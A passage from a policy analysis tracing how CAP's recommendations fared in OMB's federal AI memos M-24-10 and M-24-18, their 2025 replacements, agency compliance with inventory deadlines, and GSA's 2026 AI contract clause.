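Agencies already had to stop using AI that did not comply with the minimum practices, but CAP worried that an agency might complete every step, get a bad result and carry on. It wanted OMB to state that an agency could not use AI if it could not show a benefit, if the data were unsuitable, or if the independent reviewer was not satisfied. It also wanted OMB to say clearly that not adopting AI was always "a strong option".

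OMB did not attach a consequence to each step, but it tightened the text in several places:

- Agencies had to show through testing that a system would achieve its benefits and that they had reduced its risks, or else they "should not" use it. The draft had softened this with "to the extent practicable".
- Where an agency could not measure a system's benefits, its analysis should show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. The draft had asked only for "a good fit".
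- Agencies had to stop using a system with unacceptable risks if their mitigation did not reduce those risks enough. In the draft, the duty applied only if mitigation was "not practicable".

The last of these resembles CAP's request about risks found during monitoring. OMB rejected the bans that other groups had proposed, arguing that the memo already addressed their concerns while leaving room for beneficial uses. It cited its instruction to weigh benefits against risks, which left agencies more latitude than a ban would have.

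### Disability and union activity

CAP argued that policymakers too often reduce disabled people's interests in AI to accessibility. It wanted disability named in both definitions, a new entry in the rights list for AI that affects disabled people, and a federal chief accessibility officer. OMB expanded the rights list to include decisions about reasonable accommodation at work and protective actions for disabled people. It also named people with disabilities among the communities whose perspectives it wanted agencies to include. OMB did not explain why it left out the broader entry. One likely reason is that it preferred specific uses to broad categories, and CAP's wording would have covered almost any system that affected disabled people.

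CAP also wanted the employment entry to mention collective bargaining, workplace organising and union membership. OMB did not add these, although workplace surveillance stayed on the list and could cover some monitoring of union activity. OMB did clarify that federal employees could be among the people an agency had to consult, and that agencies still had to meet their bargaining obligations. It left some other labour proposals to principles that the Secretary of Labor was preparing under the executive order.

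### Office software, grants and regulatory powers

As in July, CAP warned that generative AI was being added to office software that nearly every agency already had, whereas the draft treated it as something agencies would buy in the future. CAP wanted the federal chief information officer's office to write guidance before agencies enabled these features widely.

OMB did not address this request in its response. It refused a broader request from commenters who wanted agencies to hold off on AI until the government had finished the executive order's preliminary steps. OMB replied that promoting innovation was "a core objective" of the memo, as both statute and the order required. In the final memo, OMB told agencies to set up adequate safeguards for generative AI but did not make them wait for central guidance.

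CAP was inconsistent about whether the draft covered grants. In one passage it described the draft as binding on contractors and grantees, and in another it asked OMB to make sure that grants to state and local governments were covered. The draft applied to AI used "by or on behalf of" agencies and did not mention grantees. OMB kept grants out of scope because the two AI statutes and the executive order were about agencies' own use, but it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for awarding money.

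CAP's last major request was to revive M-21-06's requirement that agencies list their legal powers to regulate AI. According to CAP, only the Department of Health and Human Services had published its list. CAP thought a full set would help Congress and the public judge whether new laws were needed. OMB did not discuss the idea in its response. The request was reasonable in itself but fit awkwardly in a memo about how agencies use AI.

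### Procurement

CAP asked OMB to clarify that the guidance covered contractors. It also wanted agencies to check vendors' claims before and after a purchase, and to share their findings, particularly about false claims, across government. The joint letter asked for labour standards in AI contracts. It also called for agencies to avoid surveillance and management software that harms workers, and to reach an agreement with workers' representatives before buying or deploying AI.

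OMB's answer was section 5(d) of the memo, which consists of recommendations. It advised agencies to:

- obtain documentation of a system's capabilities, known limitations and data sources
- regularly evaluate contractors' claims about effectiveness and risk management, including by testing the product where they planned to use it
- require enough monitoring after the award of a contract
- retain rights to their data, and consider terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on it without permission
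- consider contract terms that require testing and safeguards for generative AI

The advice on vendors' claims is close to CAP's request and slightly stronger than the draft's, which had not mentioned claims about risk management. OMB did not set up a shared record of false claims, though its interagency council would share lessons more generally. Section 5(d) contains no labour standards, and the memo's separate requirement to consult affected communities does not give workers the veto requested in the joint letter.

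OMB also dropped a step towards firmer contracts from the final memo. The draft would have given the interagency council 180 days to recommend which documents agencies should require from AI vendors.

OMB deferred mandatory contract terms without rejecting CAP's position. It explained that it had left them out because Congress and the president had provided for a separate action on procurement, which became memorandum M-24-18 later in 2024. In the meantime, the minimum practices put some indirect pressure on vendors, because agencies were not supposed to use a rights-impacting product if they could not get enough information to assess it.

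### Reactions on 28 March 2024

CAP responded on the day OMB issued the memo with a short statement, *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. Nelson said that the administration had turned the Blueprint, whose development she had led, from a plan into "a foundation". She called the government's AI rules among the most thoughtful and comprehensive in the world, and argued that protecting rights would encourage innovation.

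Nelson's brief press statement did not mention waivers, data privacy, grants or procurement. Given its length, the omissions do not show that CAP had given up on these issues. But readers would not have learned from it that OMB had turned down many of the requests CAP had made less than four months earlier.

Two of CAP's partners on the January list were more critical. The ACLU welcomed the memo's broad scope and the new transparency about waivers, but thought the exceptions for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. The Brennan Center (2024) objected that agencies had "too much leeway to opt out". It wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, with OMB able to review and challenge them. CAP had also asked for a second look at the Chief AI Officer's decisions, but the Brennan Center wanted the review to come from outside the agency.

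None of the three statements mentioned the change to "principal basis". The ACLU described rights-impacting AI as covering effects on "communities", a word OMB had removed from the definition.

OMB's case was strongest on national security. Besides the executive order's exclusion, it pointed out that the 2022 Act's requirements did not apply to the intelligence agencies and that federal law limits which systems can qualify as national security systems. On law enforcement, it argued that existing laws and policies already restricted what agencies could publish. Its case on waivers was weaker, because it cited no law requiring it to leave the final decision to an agency's own officer, and publishing a waiver does not help much if nobody outside the agency can formally challenge it.

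## Compliance, procurement rules and replacement, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, less than three months after M-24-10, CAP published its next major work on the subject, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, written with Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy organisation. The report made more than 80 recommendations for using existing laws to regulate AI across the economy. CAP had earlier asked OMB to make agencies list their powers to regulate AI, but OMB had not done so. The report listed some of these powers for a sample of agencies.

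In the opening chapter, *The White House*, the groups listed federal grants and contracts among the tools the White House and OMB could use to address AI risks. CAP was still interested in grants, which OMB had left out of M-24-10. In the accompanying fact sheet, *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI*, Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues (2024) urged OMB to consider going beyond Biden's executive order.

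The groups presented their ideas as options and accepted that some might not be worth pursuing. They had not analysed the litigation risk. This omission mattered for contracts because the appeals courts already disagreed about how much power the 1949 procurement Act gave a president.

### M-24-18 and the terms of AI contracts

OMB issued separate rules for AI procurement, as it had said it would. It asked the public for ideas in March 2024 and released memorandum M-24-18 on 3 October, according to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024).

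Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave agencies until 1 November to identify contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and another month to bring them into line. Contracts for such AI had to do several things:

- oblige the vendor to supply the information the agency needed to monitor the system and comply with M-24-10
- give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real-world conditions, or have the vendor regularly supply results from such tests
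- let the agency evaluate performance and risks for as long as the contract lasted

Agencies had to use their own data for independent evaluations and, where practicable, keep it from the vendor. They also had to consider asking for eight kinds of information, including the source of the training data and the system's performance for different demographic groups. They had to require this information in the contract only if they needed it to comply with law or policy.

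AI contracts in general had to specify ownership rights and explain how the vendor would manage data, including disclosure of copyrighted training material. Young listed a permanent ban on training commercial models with agency data as a best practice. Agencies "should" also require vendors to identify potential biases and ways to reduce them.

CAP got much of what it wanted on vendors' claims. M-24-10 had only advised agencies to obtain documentation and test products, whereas M-24-18 made much of this compulsory for the riskiest uses. However, the terms set no labour standards, which CAP's joint letter had requested. M-24-18 also excluded AI that a contractor chose to use incidentally in its work, so OMB again did not adopt Conner's idea of making contractors assess all their own AI.

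The rules were also weak on office software. They did not apply to common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. They probably did apply if an agency bought a customised version or used the product mainly for its AI. The rules therefore did not cover some of the generative features that CAP had warned about.

### The December 2024 deadline

Most systems that needed safeguards did not have all of them by 1 December 2024. The federal Chief Information Officers Council, in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), counted 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses as of 16 December. OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them. Agencies most often needed more time for independent evaluations, mitigation of emerging risks and impact assessments. When deciding on requests, OMB considered whether switching off the AI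 would interrupt critical government work.

An agency needed an extension if even one practice was unfinished, so having one did not mean that it had done nothing. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, reported as federal chief information officer that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", which understates how common they were, since they covered nine uses in ten.

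The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 of the 227 uses, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. The totals therefore reflect that department's progress more than the government's as a whole.

The inventory grew as more agencies reported. It held 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, 351 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The figure of 206 extensions comes from the earlier count and should not be compared with the 351.

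Waivers are harder to assess. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB had told agencies to report them, but the council's summary gave a total only for extensions. The summary therefore does not show whether waivers became the loophole that CAP had feared.

### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. M-24-10 remained in effect because it was also based on statutes. But on 23 January, in Executive Order 14179, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18.

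On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI, and M-24-18 with M-25-22, on buying it. M-24-18's requirements for ordinary AI contracts had applied to new solicitations only since 23 March, eleven days earlier.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the new policies as a fundamental shift from the previous administration, but OMB kept much of the earlier structure. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, retained Chief AI Officers, compliance plans and annual inventories. It merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept a list of purposes presumed to fall within it. Agencies had a year to apply the new minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it.

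The table sets M-24-10's fifteen practices against the new ones.

| M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept |
| Real-world testing | Pre-deployment testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent evaluation | Independent review, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Kept |
| Risk review at least once a year | Periodic review, with no fixed interval |
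| Mitigation of new risks | Kept |
| Operator training | Kept |
| Human oversight and fail-safes | Kept |
| Inventory entry and notice to people who deal with the service | Inventory entry kept, notice dropped |
| Assessment and mitigation of discrimination | No separate practice, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Consultation with affected communities | Feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate |
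| Monitoring for discrimination | Part of general monitoring |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Dropped |
| Human review and remedies | Kept, where appropriate |
| Opt-out | Dropped |

The change substantially weakens protections against discrimination but does not remove them entirely. Agencies must still assess effects on "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties" (memo quoted in ML Strategies, 2025). They are no longer specifically required to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, or to reduce disparities that are not illegal.

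The loss of notice also weakens the right to human review. A veteran whose benefits claim fails because of AI can still seek human review where appropriate, but may not know that AI was used.

The waiver rules changed much less. The Chief AI Officer still grants waivers, and agencies must still report them publicly. OMB did add an exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration, if the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them.

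On procurement, OMB remained concerned, as it had been in M-24-18, about agencies depending on a single vendor and companies training commercial models on agency data. It also added a preference for American AI. The law firm Wiley covers both memoranda in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

### How much continuity there was

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classified their AI largely as they had before. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies relabeled 175 of the matched uses they had flagged as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, about 85%, as high-impact. They downgraded the other 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and gave the high-impact label to eight uses they had not previously flagged.

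Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which was one of CAP's partners in January 2024, also told FedScoop that the administration had kept a significant number of the earlier practices.

This is good evidence of which systems the rules cover, but it shows little about what affected people can expect. A system could keep its label from one year to the next even if the agency no longer had to offer an opt-out or notify anyone. The rules on internal management carried over more fully than the protections that individuals could use themselves.

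Critics have focused on the definition of high-impact AI, which must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, since AI usually informs a human decision. She thought asking whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all would be easier.

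These are fair objections, but they apply to M-24-10 too. That memo already contained both "principal basis" and "control or significantly influence", though Brookings describes the first as the Trump administration's replacement for the second. The narrower phrase, "principal basis", does seem to be having the effect its wording suggested. More than half of the 32 downgrades relied on it, and agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not.

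M-24-10's list of rights-impacting AI uses included hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### The 2025 inventory and the April 2026 deadline

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses.

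| Inventory | AI uses | Uses needing minimum practices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

Part of the fall in the share since January 2025 comes from a change in what NASA reports. Its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

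The inventory also does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative, according to Brookings. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies could certify that they used certain off-the-shelf commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use was high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's practices. Compliance was patchy, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found after contacting 28 agencies:

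- **Veterans Affairs** said it had complied, and filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- **Labor** reported that it had paused or stopped anything that did not comply. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
- **NASA** said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
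- **State** gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.
- **Energy** relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which freed them from the practices.
- **Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation** had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions.

Homeland Security's silence matters most because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to identify people by photographing them and searching a database for a biometric match. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

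Brookings found that the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Outsiders therefore often cannot check whether an agency did the required work. The missing information does not prove that the agency skipped it, and agencies first published many of the incomplete entries before the deadline. Friedler said that the Veterans Affairs entries were less detailed than in 2024.

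Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the department did not class as high-impact. Reclassifying a system may be easier than waiving practices, since it exempts the system from all of them at once.

### Newer terms for AI vendors

Since mid-2025 the administration's new demands on vendors have been partly about political bias. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes an action plan and three executive orders from July 2025. In one of the orders, Trump told agencies to buy only large language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* (2025) reported a White House directive on ideological bias that December, in which OMB told agencies to put the two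 principles into their contracts.

The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, from March 2026, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA had dropped that licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

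The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe its main requirements. Vendors must:

- make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory
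- report within seven days any material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours
- apply the relevant terms to subcontractors that handle government data

The government may test an AI model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" after commenters objected to it.

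Parts of GSA's clause are close to what CAP wanted in 2023, particularly the government's right to test a product after buying it. GSA also expressly included AI-enabled document and productivity tools, the kind of software CAP had warned about. But the clause normally excludes AI that contractors use only internally, as M-24-18 largely did. Under M-24-18, agencies were also to consider asking for results by demographic group to expose discrimination, while GSA left the government to decide how to test for bias.

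GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, which let it act before a formal rulemaking. It planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across government can use. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.
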